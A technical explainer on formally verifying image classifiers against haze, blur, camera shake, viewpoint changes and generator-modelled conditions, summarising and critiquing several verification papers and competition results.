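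Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using ExactLine to look for counterexamples before calling a slower complete verifier. For uniform haze, ExactLine can replace that verifier, because every hazy version of the picture lies on the line. It also finds all the failing bands, whereas a halving search finds only the lowest threshold. It is therefore the better first choice for a ReLU network and a known haze colour.

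A general verifier is necessary once there is more than one unknown. Suppose the haze is grey, and the engineer knows only that its colour C is between 0.7 and 1. The formula is then not linear, because it contains εC, the product of two unknowns. We can replace this product with a new unknown w, where 0.7ε ≤ w ≤ ε. Each hazy value becomes x − εx + w, which is linear, and the query covers exactly the same pictures. Coloured haze needs three such unknowns, one each for red, green and blue.

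### What the proofs added to DeepCert's tests

Paterson and colleagues compared thresholds from tests with thresholds from Marabou. The two methods agreed on all of the first 30 correctly classified pictures of the 70 km/h sign, with models 1A and 1B. This suggests that early failures are uncommon for such pictures, but even if the 30 had been chosen at random, finding no disagreements would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 10 per cent.

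They then used 30 CIFAR-10 pictures and models 4A and 4B, two small networks that correctly classify only 49 and 47 per cent of clear pictures. Sample 14, a picture of a truck, gave different thresholds on model 4A.

| Haze level | Answer of model 4A |
|---|---|
| 0.002, 0.035, 0.05 | Truck (correct) |
| 0.0723, 0.1, 0.15 | Automobile |
| 0.18, 0.2, 0.3 | Truck (correct) |
| 0.365 | Bird |

Both the published paper and the preprint have 0.03 in this list, but Paterson and colleagues almost certainly meant 0.3, because the value comes between 0.2 and 0.365 and the rest of the list rises steadily.

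Binary search with tests put the threshold at 0.365, because the model is correct at 0.25 and the search never checked below that level. Marabou found the failure at 0.0723, about a fifth of the tested threshold. If the truck were 50 m away, the model would first fail when visibility dropped to about 2 km, but judging by the tests, it would seem safe down to about 330 m.

Paterson and colleagues correctly conclude that guarantees require formal verification, but sample 14 mainly shows the weakness of halving. A grid of tests with a step of 0.1 would have found the failure, since the classifier is wrong at 0.1.

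### Traps in practice

Many classifiers end with a softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Marabou needs the scores before this step. According to the Contextual Robustness documentation, users should therefore save a copy of the network without the softmax, which they can do with a provided function. Removing the softmax doesn't affect the answer, because it never changes the order of the classes.

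Ties can keep a counterexample from showing up as a misclassification when the engineer runs the classifier. The query counts a tie as a failure, and a solver may well return a point where two scores are exactly equal, such as ε = 0.05 in the one-pixel example. The software then has to pick one of the tied classes and may pick the correct one. Testing a slightly higher haze level usually shows whether the classifier misclassifies the image.

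Rounding in computer arithmetic causes similar trouble when the margin is close to zero. Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample can earn points if its scores miss the condition by no more than 0.0001, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. An engineer can make a proof safer by requiring a margin of at least, say, 0.001 instead of any margin above zero.

Image files also round colour values to steps of 1/255, so each value in a hazy picture can differ from the formula by up to 1/510, or about 0.002. This is about the size of the smallest L∞ change that fools model 1A on two of the six published sign pictures. Rounding errors are unlikely to form the worst-case pattern, but a proof for the exact line does not rule it out. Covering rounded pictures requires a separate error term for each value, which adds 3,072 free unknowns and makes the query much harder to solve.

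Verifiers make mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that report false proofs. When safety depends on a proof, it is sensible to check it with a second verifier that uses a different method.

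### What verifiers could handle by 2026

The yearly competition is the best guide to the size of network that verifiers can handle. In 2025 and 2026, the rules capped the total time for a benchmark at about six hours, which allows between 20 seconds and about 20 minutes for most problems. The tools ran on rented cloud machines, most of them with one graphics processor. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came a close second. It settled 92 per cent of the main-track problems and gave no wrong answers.

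The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 image benchmarks. Where the problems in a benchmark had different time limits, it gives the average limit.

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Free inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted camera indoors (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 209 s | 99 of 100 |
| Slanted digits | 0.3 to 0.9 million | 792 | 300 s | 72 of 72 |
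| Generated pictures of a car ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 1,029 s | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | About 0.07 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers, which use more complicated functions than ReLU, are the smallest networks in the table and have the lowest share of settled problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the scoring was unlikely to expose a false proof because most problems with a known counterexample had already been removed from the benchmark. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

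The traffic-sign problems use the same German collection as DeepCert, but they allow small independent changes to every pixel. The networks have weights of only +1 or −1, which saves memory. All 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the problems safe.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses haze or blur. The first three in the table are the closest. In MetaRoom, each pixel has its own limits, so α,β-CROWN's 93 proofs hold for every allowed camera position, but some of its six counterexamples may be spurious. The slanted digits and the pictures of a car come from generator networks placed in front of the network under test, much like a prepended layer.

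A haze query has only one free input, which should make it easier than most of these problems, but that input covers a wide range, which makes it harder. The car pictures have five inputs that may each vary only slightly, while increasing haze from 0 to 0.5 changes the picture so much that many ReLUs switch on or off.

Paterson and colleagues ran their proofs only on their smallest networks. They tested model 3A, a convolutional network with 98.8 per cent accuracy on clear signs, but did not verify it. A haze proof for a network like 3A is probably feasible, because verifiers now settle most problems on convolutional networks with millions of parameters. ExactLine is an alternative if the query times out.

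## Proving the absence of failures under blur and camera shake

Gaussian blur, unlike haze, does not change an image linearly with its strength, so Paterson and colleagues wrote a verifier query only for haze and relied on testing for blur.

The obstacle is the kernel, the small grid of weights used to average each pixel with its neighbours. The table gives the Gaussian weights for a row of five pixels.

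| σ in pixels | Centre | Each nearest neighbour | Each outer pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.106 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.403 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.222 | 0.152 |

As σ grows, the weight of the nearest neighbours rises and then falls. The image therefore follows a curve through pixel space, whereas under haze it follows a straight line.

### A kernel that is linear in its strength

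Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, replace the curve with a straight line. They make every weight in the kernel a linear function of a strength z between 0 and 1:

K(z) = A·z + B

A and B are fixed grids of numbers. At z = 0 the kernel must leave the picture unchanged, so B has a 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else. At z = 1 it must equal the full blur kernel P, so A = P − B.

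Take camera shake along a 45° diagonal on a 3-by-3 grid. The full kernel has 1/3 in the centre, in the upper right corner and in the lower left corner. In between, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3, the two corner weights are z/3, and the other six weights stay at 0. If the centre pixel is 1.0 and its two diagonal neighbours are 0.2 and 0.3, the new value is

(1 − 2z/3) × 1.0 + (z/3) × (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 − 0.5z

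It falls steadily from 1 to 0.5, the average of the three values.

Every other pixel also changes linearly, because the clear picture is fixed and only the weights vary. Brückner and Lomuscio apply A and B to the whole picture once, before the verifier starts, and store the results in a prepended layer whose only input is z. If x is the clear picture and x_P the fully blurred one, the layer outputs

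x + z(x_P − x)

This is the haze formula with the fully blurred picture in place of the haze colour. A verifier can therefore split the range of z as it would split a range of haze levels, and ExactLine could find every strength at which a ReLU network fails.

Brückner and Lomuscio wrote such kernels for camera shake at 0° (horizontal), 45°, 90° and 135°, for box blur (an even average over a square) and for sharpening. The weights in each kernel add up to 1 at every strength, so an evenly coloured area keeps its brightness.

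### What a strength of 0.5 means

At z = 0.5 the picture is an even mix of the sharp and fully blurred versions, which usually differs from a narrower blur. For example, a horizontal nine-pixel blur at z = 0.5 leaves a bright vertical line, one pixel wide on a black background, at 56 per cent of its brightness, with a faint band on either side. A full five-pixel blur spreads the same line over five pixels at 20 per cent each. A classifier could easily classify the mixed picture correctly and misclassify the one with the five-pixel blur.

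A camera can produce exactly this mix by holding still for half the exposure and sweeping across nine pixels during the other half, because the sensor adds the two together. But a proof for every z from 0 to 1 at size 9 does not cover a steady sweep across five pixels.

An engineer can cover the shorter sweeps with a chain of queries that take the kernel from sharp to a three-pixel streak, then from three pixels to five, five to seven, and seven to nine. For horizontal shake, this chain includes every length exactly. For example, a four-pixel streak puts a weight of 0.25 on each of the three middle pixels and 0.125 on each of the two outer ones, which equals 37.5 per cent of the three-pixel kernel plus 62.5 per cent of the five-pixel kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio's formula allows such steps, although all their experiments start from the sharp picture.

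### Results for a network with 11.7 million parameters

Brückner and Lomuscio tested kernel sizes of 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels and maximum strengths from 0.2 to 1, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per query. A maximum of 0.4 means the query covers every z from 0 to 0.4. Their largest network was a ResNet18, a common convolutional design, with 11.7 million parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and chose 50 test pictures that it classified correctly. The table shows for how many of those pictures the verifier, Venus, proved that no box blur in the range causes an error.

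| Kernel size | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 0.8 | Up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 45 | 43 | 37 | 32 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| 7 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 22 | 14 |
| 9 | 46 | 43 | 37 | 22 | 10 |

Venus found a counterexample for each of the remaining pictures. At size 9, there were 4 failures at strengths up to 0.2 and 40 at strengths up to 1.

Changing the size between 5 and 9 makes little difference until the strength reaches 1. At strengths up to 0.6, the network does slightly better at sizes 7 and 9 than at size 5. This is probably because the sharp picture is still visible, and a very wide blur adds little more than a smooth layer over it, much like haze. The sharp picture disappears only at full strength, where the width of the blur determines how much detail is left.

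All 11,400 queries on this network and three small networks for handwritten digits were settled without a timeout. The published times appear to be totals for each group of pictures. If so, a ResNet18 query took between 75 and 300 seconds on average, and a digit query about two seconds. Since the haze and blur queries have the same form, these results are also good evidence that haze proofs are feasible for networks of this size.

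The 26-pixel streak in the earlier passing-car example shrinks to about five pixels on a 32-pixel sign. At size 5 and full strength, Venus proved the ResNet18 safe against horizontal shake for 30 of the 50 pictures and found failures for the other 20.

The direction of the shake can matter a great deal. The next table gives the number of failures at size 9 and full strength.

| Change | Digit networks, of 45 | ResNet18, of 50 |
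|---|---|---|
| Shake at 0° (horizontal) | 19 | 31 |
| Shake at 45° | 29 | 33 |
| Shake at 90° (vertical) | 9 | 33 |
| Shake at 135° | 32 | 29 |
| Box blur | 36 | 40 |
| Sharpening | 2 | 10 |

The digit networks fail more than three times as often at 135° as at 90°. Handwritten digits contain many upright strokes, and vertical shake does little damage to these because it smears them along their length. Part of the difference comes from the kernels, because nine pixels along a diagonal span about 1.4 times the distance of nine pixels in a row. The ResNet18 fails about equally often in all four directions, so a pattern found on one task may not hold for another.

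### Allowing every kernel at once

Using a separate query for each blur direction and size leaves the directions and sizes in between unchecked. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022), in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, tried to cover all kernels of a given size with a single query. For each pixel, they find the smallest and largest values in the surrounding square and let the pixel take any value in that range. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the values in its square, which always lies in that range, so a proof covers every blur of that size in every direction.

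The resulting set contains far more images than blur can produce. In the 45° example, shake can lower the centre pixel from 1.0 to 0.5, but this method lets it fall to 0.2 or below. The method also lets each pixel vary independently of the others. With a 3-by-3 square, every pixel of a stroke two pixels wide has a neighbour in the background, so the whole stroke can take the background colour. The set then includes a blank image, from which no classifier can identify the original.

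Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented this method and ran it on four groups of networks. It did not prove robustness for any problem at any kernel size. At size 3, it produced counterexamples for 196 of 197 problems and timed out on the other. They add that Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's own experiments, on small classifiers, reached at most 30 per cent verified accuracy at kernel size 3.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed concluded that fully connected networks become less robust as they gain neurons and layers. The verifier they used, DeepPoly, is incomplete, so some of the measured decline may come from DeepPoly losing precision on deeper networks rather than from the networks becoming less robust.

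The counterexamples are also hard to use. Every pixel in them has changed by its own amount, so they usually don't match any single kernel or show the direction or length of the shake. A counterexample from Brückner and Lomuscio's method comes with a named kernel and one number, so an engineer can reproduce it in a line of code.

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, by Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), makes it possible to count some of the false alarms. Their tool, VeriS, represents blur by the same straight line from the sharp picture to the blurred one. They ran VeriS and an extended version of the broad method on 540 problems with horizontal blur. The broad method returned 540 counterexamples. VeriS proved 386 of the same problems safe, found genuine failures in 133 and timed out on 21. At least 386 of the broad method's counterexamples were therefore spurious for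 horizontal blur.

Across all three blur directions and three image networks, the results depended strongly on the maximum strength:

| Maximum strength | Proved | Failed | Timeout (30 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

VeriS also covers audio and heart recordings. It produced proofs for 64 per cent of 5,508 problems and counterexamples for another 14 per cent. The abstract counts both as successes, giving a rate of 78 per cent.

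The audio and heart problems include stretching and squeezing the recording in time, a change that varies with position. Its formula contains absolute values, which verifiers handle badly. VeriS rewrites |v| as ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) and merges some of the layers. The verifiers solved 947 of the 1,944 problems of this kind with these steps and none without them. Image warping leads to similar formulas, but the experiments do not include it.

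### Separate weights and pixel noise

A single strength z controls all the weights of a kernel together, so it can't describe a lopsided streak, and mixing the 0° and 45° kernels produces two crossed streaks instead of one at 30°. It also doesn't account for sensor noise, which usually accompanies blur in poor light. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriDou, a tool that addresses both problems.

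VeriDou treats each chosen weight of the kernel as a separate unknown with its own lower and upper limits. A kernel with a single 1 away from the centre shifts the picture, so the altered picture is the clear one plus small amounts of shifted copies. VeriDou then adds an independent error of up to 0.04 to each pixel value, or to half of them. The combined change is still linear and fits into one prepended layer. But that layer has up to 25 inputs for a 5-by-5 kernel and another 3,072 for the noise in a small colour picture, so splitting the input ranges no longer works well.

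Duong and colleagues built 14,340 problems from five groups of networks. 8,400 of these involve seven fixed directions of shake, 3,240 involve ranges of directions such as 0° to 30°, and 2,700 involve arbitrary kernels. The verifiers had 30 seconds for each problem. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the 300 problems with horizontal shake, for each kind of change.

| What may vary | Proved | Failed | Timeout |
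|---|---|---|---|
| One strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Separate weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Separate weights, noise on half the values | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Separate weights, noise on all values | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* gives this result as a fall in proved robustness from 56.3 to 16.7 per cent. Most of the fall comes from the noise. Freeing the weights reduces the number of proofs by 34, and adding noise to all values reduces it by another 85.

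The verifiers often run out of time on arbitrary kernels. In one group of 300 problems, α,β-CROWN found 81 failures when a fifth of the kernel weights were free, but only 58 when all of them were. Freeing more weights should not remove any failures, and timeouts rose from 87 to 168, so the lower count is almost certainly due to the 30-second limit.

### Whether VeriDou's pictures are still blurred pictures

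Real blur redistributes light without adding or removing any, so the weights of its kernel are never negative and add up to 1. VeriDou's definition limits each weight separately but doesn't limit their sum. If the five weights of a horizontal streak may each change by up to 0.1 in either direction, their sum can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. This changes the exposure, so an even grey area of 0.4 can become anything from 0.2 to 0.6. The set also includes kernels with negative weights on the neighbours, which sharpen the picture instead of blurring it.

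The worked example in Duong and colleagues, a 5-by-5 kernel for directions from 0° to 45°, has the same problem. The kernel has 11 free weights, each between 0 and 1/5, so their sum ranges from 0 to 2.2. A sum of 0 makes the picture black, and a sum of 2.2 makes it more than twice as bright as the original.

All four researchers behind VeriDou also wrote the VeriS paper. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* warns that separately controlled weights need not add up to 1 and may lead to spurious solutions.

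The separate limits can also make the set too small. Duong and colleagues prove that their kernels include every single-strength kernel, but their proof does not account for the limits. A full five-pixel streak lowers the centre weight from 1 to 0.2. If each weight may change by only 0.1, the set excludes that streak, so a proof over the set does not cover it.

A small change would fix both problems for a streak in a known direction. The engineer lets each of the four neighbours' weights vary from 0 to 1/5 and sets the centre weight to 1 minus their sum. The weights then always sum to 1, and none is negative because the centre weight stays between 1/5 and 1. The set contains the sharp picture, the full five-pixel streak and lopsided streaks in between. It fits Brückner and Lomuscio's formula, which allows several strengths, and needs only four unknowns. For a range of directions, the verifier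 also needs the condition that the neighbours' weights total at most 1, which is linear too.

In their main comparison, Duong and colleagues count a counterexample only if it resembles the original image, with an LPIPS distance of at most 0.4. LPIPS compares an image network's internal responses to two images. It is meant to match human judgement, and identical images have a distance of 0. A low distance suggests that the original label is still right, but Duong and colleagues don't report asking people whether 0.4 is low enough.

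But the filter doesn't test whether a camera could have produced the picture. A slightly brighter picture with a little noise is close to the original, even though it contains no blur. The filter may also distort the comparison between methods. Strong blur changes a picture a lot, so the filter discards some real blur failures found with a single strength, while keeping failures that combine small changes of weight with noise.

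### How to read the failure rates

According to Duong and colleagues, separate weights and noise together produce failures in 65 to 99 per cent of problems for four of the five groups of networks, compared with 0 to 20 per cent for noise alone. The rate is 24 per cent for the fifth group, Oval21, which consists of three CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand adversarial changes. The table compares these rates with those from an ablation, an experiment that weakens parts of the method in turn.

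| Networks | Noise alone (%) | Weights and noise, main comparison (%) | Weights up to 0.1 and noise up to 0.04, ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oval21 | 5 | 24 | 20 |
| MNIST digits | 5 | 75 | 33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 20 | 65 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 99 | 88 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 99 | 75 |

The two sets of figures for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, seem to conflict. In the main comparison, the rate is 53 per cent with a single strength, 89 per cent with separate weights and 99 per cent with noise as well. In the ablation, it is 20 per cent with noise of 0.01 alone, 70 per cent when the weights can also change by 0.1, and 75 per cent when the noise rises to 0.04.

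The most likely cause of the gap between 99 and 75 per cent is the limit on the weights. The ablation allows a change of 0.1, while the worked example allows 0.2, and all five groups have lower rates in the ablation. The noise limit can't explain the gap, because it is 0.04 in both cases. The similarity filter can't explain it either, since filtering lowers the count and the main comparison has the higher count. If the weight limit is the cause, the headline rates depend heavily on a value that Duong and colleagues chose without reference to any camera.

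The noise-only baseline may also have used less noise than stated. The stated noise limit for the main comparison is 0.04, but its noise-only rates for Oval21, MNIST and CIFAR-100 are the same as the ablation's rates at 0.01. A rate of 0 per cent for an ordinary CIFAR-100 network would also be surprising at 0.04, which is about 10/255 and exceeds the 8/255 that researchers commonly allow for adversarial examples on such pictures. If the baseline's limit was 0.01, the difference between its rates and those for the combined changes is partly due to its weaker noise.

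VeriDou's counterexamples are therefore best understood as adversarial examples with some filtering. They prove that the networks fail on some picture in the set, but not that a shaking camera with ordinary sensor noise would produce such a picture. VeriDou's proofs are more valuable because the 50 for horizontal shake hold for every combination of weights and noise within the limits, including the worst noise pattern, which no single-strength query covers.

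With all these methods, allowing a broader set of image changes makes a proof stronger but harder to obtain. It also makes counterexamples easier to find but less informative. It makes sense to start with a single kernel and strength, where a failure is easy to interpret, and to let the kernel weights vary and add noise only for images that pass.

### Rotated, shifted and tilted views

A camera that moves during the exposure blurs the picture, but if a knock or a loose mount moves it beforehand, the picture is sharp and taken from a different viewpoint. Viewpoint changes are harder to verify than the blur kernels because a pixel's value can jump from dark to light and back as edges move past it.

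Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, enclose each pixel's curve between straight lines. To find a lower limit for a rotation, they calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fit two lines below those values. The curve might still dip below the lines between samples, so they calculate how fast it can change, use this to bound the deepest dip, and lower the lines by that amount. They find the upper limit the same way. A verifier then receives two lines above and two below for every pixel, all depending on the same angle.

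With the extra line, Batten and colleagues proved 48 per cent of pictures safe for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 20 per cent when they used one line on each side. For shifts, the extra line raised the share from 0 to 32 per cent. They tested a convolutional network for handwritten digits on 50 pictures, with 30 minutes for each.

Durand and colleagues extended the method from these flat changes to camera movement in three dimensions, for flat objects such as signs. They tested it on networks from the verification competition, using 100 pictures from each of three collections. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which they proved that the network's answer stays correct.

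| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Shift of up to 1 m, along each of three axes | 50, 73, 53 | 21, 83, 24 | 0, 0, 0 |

Roll turns the camera about its line of sight. This only rotates the picture, a change engineers often include in training. Pitch (tilting up or down) and yaw (turning left or right) also distort the perspective, and the networks do much worse on them than on roll.

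The zeros for traffic signs probably reflect these particular networks more than sign recognition in general. Of the 600 problems, 178 ended in a timeout. Durand and colleagues also cite the 2023 and 2025 competition reports as earlier evidence that these networks lack robustness even to small pixel changes.

Proofs also become harder as the range of angles grows. For the digit network, the proved share falls from 76 per cent for yaw up to 1° to 57 per cent at 3°, 25 per cent at 5° and none at 10°. This is partly because the network misclassifies more pictures over a wider range, but the straight-line limits also become looser, so some of the unproved pictures may be safe. Splitting the range into smaller steps helps to distinguish real failures from loose limits. Batten and colleagues divided a 30° rotation into ten steps of 3° and proved 92.9 per cent of digit pictures safe on another network.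 Counterexamples can again be spurious, so the engineer should run the network on the exact picture at the reported angle.

When the camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the original photograph, which Durand and colleagues normally fill with black. On CIFAR-10, with yaw up to 2.5°, they proved 34 per cent of pictures safe with black edges and 42 per cent with the gap filled by a mirror image of the picture. Some failures with black edges may therefore come from the filling rather than the change of view.

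They also tested a network for pilots that detects whether the runway is visible. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. Durand and colleagues could prove its answer stable for only 16 per cent of test pictures when the camera shifted by up to 10 cm, and for 1 per cent when it turned by up to 1°.

Sampling a curve and then shifting the limits could also work for true Gaussian blur, because each pixel value changes smoothly with σ and its rate of change has a calculable bound. None of these studies tried this, so the blur thresholds that Paterson and colleagues published are still supported only by tests.

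## Conditions that no simple formula describes

Haze, camera shake and tilted views have formulas that a verifier can handle, at least approximately, but many other conditions don't. Snowflakes land in different places in every picture and settle on some surfaces but not others. Modeling fog that thickens with distance requires a depth for every pixel. A lens maker may describe the blur of its lenses with a simulation program that no verifier can analyze.

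When no simple formula describes a condition, an engineer can train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the altered picture. Its inputs are a few numbers that set the condition and, usually, the clear picture. The engineer places the generator in front of the classifier, like the prepended layer for haze, and tests or verifies the combined network over those numbers. If the search finds a failure, the counterexample is the picture that the generator makes from the failing values.

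### A wildfire detector

Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, has built an infrared wildfire detector for aircraft. *veriFIRE* describes how engineers at Elbit and researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem worked to verify it. One network scans the images for suspicious spots. A second network, with 92,481 parameters, receives two 25-by-25-pixel crops around each spot, one from an earlier frame and one from the current frame, and returns a confidence score. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. The team verified only the second network. To make test cases, they took fire-free backgrounds from real flights and added an artificial fire to the current frame.

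The simpler of their two requirements was that a brighter fire must not lower the score. The altered frame is b + st, where b is the current background, t is the pattern of the fire, and s runs from 1 (the original brightness) to 2. As with haze, the altered frames lie on a straight line, so no generator is needed. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved the requirement for 1,134 of the 2,011 samples and found counterexamples for the other 877 (44 per cent), taking no more than five minutes per sample on a single processor.

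Any drop below the score at s = 1 breaks the requirement, even a tiny one that leaves the score far above the alert threshold, so those 877 are not necessarily missed fires. But the requirement compares each score only with the one at s = 1, so a sample still passes if its score rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and then falls to 0.85 as the fire brightens.

The second requirement concerns the sensor's blur. From far away, a new fire is smaller than one pixel, but the optics spread its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The pattern depends on the fire's position within its pixel (x and y) and on a spread σ, which differs slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a simulation that calculates the 25 values from x, y and σ, and multiplying them by the fire's intensity I gives the patch. The score has to reach the threshold for every position up to half a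 pixel from the centre in each direction, and for every spread and intensity in agreed ranges.

The network that the team trained to imitate this simulation has 18,521 parameters and calculates the patch from x, y, σ and I. A fixed layer inserts the patch into the background, and the detector processes the result. Each query ran on one graphics processor with a four-hour limit.

| Outcome | Queries | Average time |
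|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 212 | 44 s |
| Proof | 548 | 8,014 s |
| Timeout | 1,251 | 14,400 s (the limit) |

*veriFIRE* also gives two different totals for its blur queries, 1,698 in the description of the set-up and 2,011 in the results. The outcomes add up to 2,011. The published average of 2,188 seconds over all queries counts each timeout as zero. If each timeout counts as four hours, the average is about 11,100 seconds, and the experiment took about 6,200 hours of GPU time.

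The team had chosen the lowest intensity by random testing, as a level that the detector handles satisfactorily. The 212 counterexamples show that it can still miss a fire of that intensity or brighter on at least one background in ten. An engineer can confirm each failure by putting its four numbers into the manufacturer's simulation and running the detector on the result. Many of the 1,251 unsettled queries may be safe, since α,β-CROWN took only 44 seconds on average to find the counterexamples it did find, but this is a guess.

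The size of the networks does not explain the timeouts. Together they have about 111,000 parameters, and Brückner and Lomuscio settled every blur query on a network with 11.7 million. However, their blur varied only in strength and changed pixel values linearly, whereas the wildfire patch varies in four ways at once and changes them nonlinearly.

### Learning a condition from pairs of pictures

The wildfire team could calculate as many training examples as they wanted. For snow or changing daylight, an engineer usually has only photographs. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed how to learn a condition from pairs of pictures, one clear and one altered. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

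- The encoder receives both pictures and compresses the alteration into a list of numbers, the hidden variables.
- The decoder receives the clear picture and the hidden variables, and rebuilds the altered picture.
- The prior network receives only the clear picture x and predicts which hidden variables are likely, as a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each.

Training reduces the errors in the rebuilt pictures and keeps the encoder's values close to the prior network's predictions. Afterwards, the engineer can choose new hidden variables and run the decoder, G, to make new altered versions of a clear picture. The allowed set is

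S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + uσ(x)) : ‖u‖ ≤ δ }

where u ranges over a ball of radius δ. The centre of the ball, u = 0, gives the most typical altered picture and not the clear one. A small radius therefore means little variation around typical fog, which is different from thin fog, and the set may not contain the clear picture at all.

Wong and Kolter tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage. An ordinarily trained network classified 67.0 per cent of the altered test pictures correctly. When they searched for the worst hidden variables within a radius of 3.9, which covers half of the encoded alterations, its accuracy fell to 17.8 per cent.

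The 12 alterations came from formulas, so this experiment shows only that an autoencoder can imitate conditions that engineers can already describe. Wong and Kolter's other main dataset is closer to the intended use because it contains about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting.

### Proofs over the hidden variables

Wu and colleagues joined generators of this kind to classifiers and verified the combined networks. They trained a separate generator, with eight hidden variables, for each condition, including fog, brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur. The last layer of each generator passes every pixel value through a sigmoid,

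ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

which keeps the value between 0 and 1. A 32-by-32 colour picture needs 3,072 of these curves, and a verifier for ReLU networks can't represent them exactly.

As with ReLUs, the verifier can enclose each curve between two straight lines. For v between −2 and 2, the curve lies above the line 0.119 + 0.105(v + 2) and below the line 0.881 + 0.105(v − 2). At v = 0 the true value is 0.5, but the lines allow any value from 0.33 to 0.67. The verifier may therefore return a picture with a value of 0.33 at that pixel, which the generator would never produce from v = 0, so the counterexample may be spurious.

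Wu and colleagues use each spurious counterexample to tighten the lines, a method known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Run the verifier. If it finds no counterexample, the requirement holds, because the enclosure includes every picture in the allowed set.
3. If it finds one, compare the input and output of every sigmoid. If they all match the true curve, the counterexample is real.
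4. Otherwise, add tighter limits where they do not match, and return to step 2.

In the example, the new lower limit passes through the true point and equals 0.5 + 0.25v for negative v and 0.5 + 0.19v for positive v. This rules out 0.33 at v = 0 without excluding any true value. Wu and colleagues proved that two straight pieces are always enough to remove a spurious point. Because every extra limit makes the next query harder, they add at most 30 in the first round and double that maximum in each later round. Adding finer limits to every sigmoid from the start gave worse results.

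Refinement increased the average radius that Wu and colleagues could prove on fog and slanted digits by only 5 to 13 per cent, compared with the same verifier without refinement. It also raised the average time from 8–76 seconds to 58–192 seconds, depending on the networks.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified pictures were proved safe, with a time limit of 20 minutes per picture. For the rest, verification failed or timed out.

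| Condition | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Digits, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

Fog looks like the hardest condition for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but the rows are not strictly comparable because each generator scales the radius differently. A given radius does not correspond to a fixed visibility in metres or blur in pixels. For one classifier in fog, switching generators cut the average proved radius from 0.287 to 0.194. The CIFAR-10 classifiers also have only a few thousand parameters.

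The proofs revealed a difference between two classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy. On generated slanted digits, the adversarially trained classifier got 79.5 per cent right and one trained differently got 78.7. But at a radius of 0.1, Wu and colleagues could prove only half as many digits safe for the second classifier as for the first.

### Better pictures, fewer proofs

By 2024, the verifier α,β-CROWN could split the ranges of sigmoids and other curved functions directly, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends the approach from classifiers to driving controllers. It joins a decoder to each of two controllers and divides the hidden variables into regions according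 to the control action.

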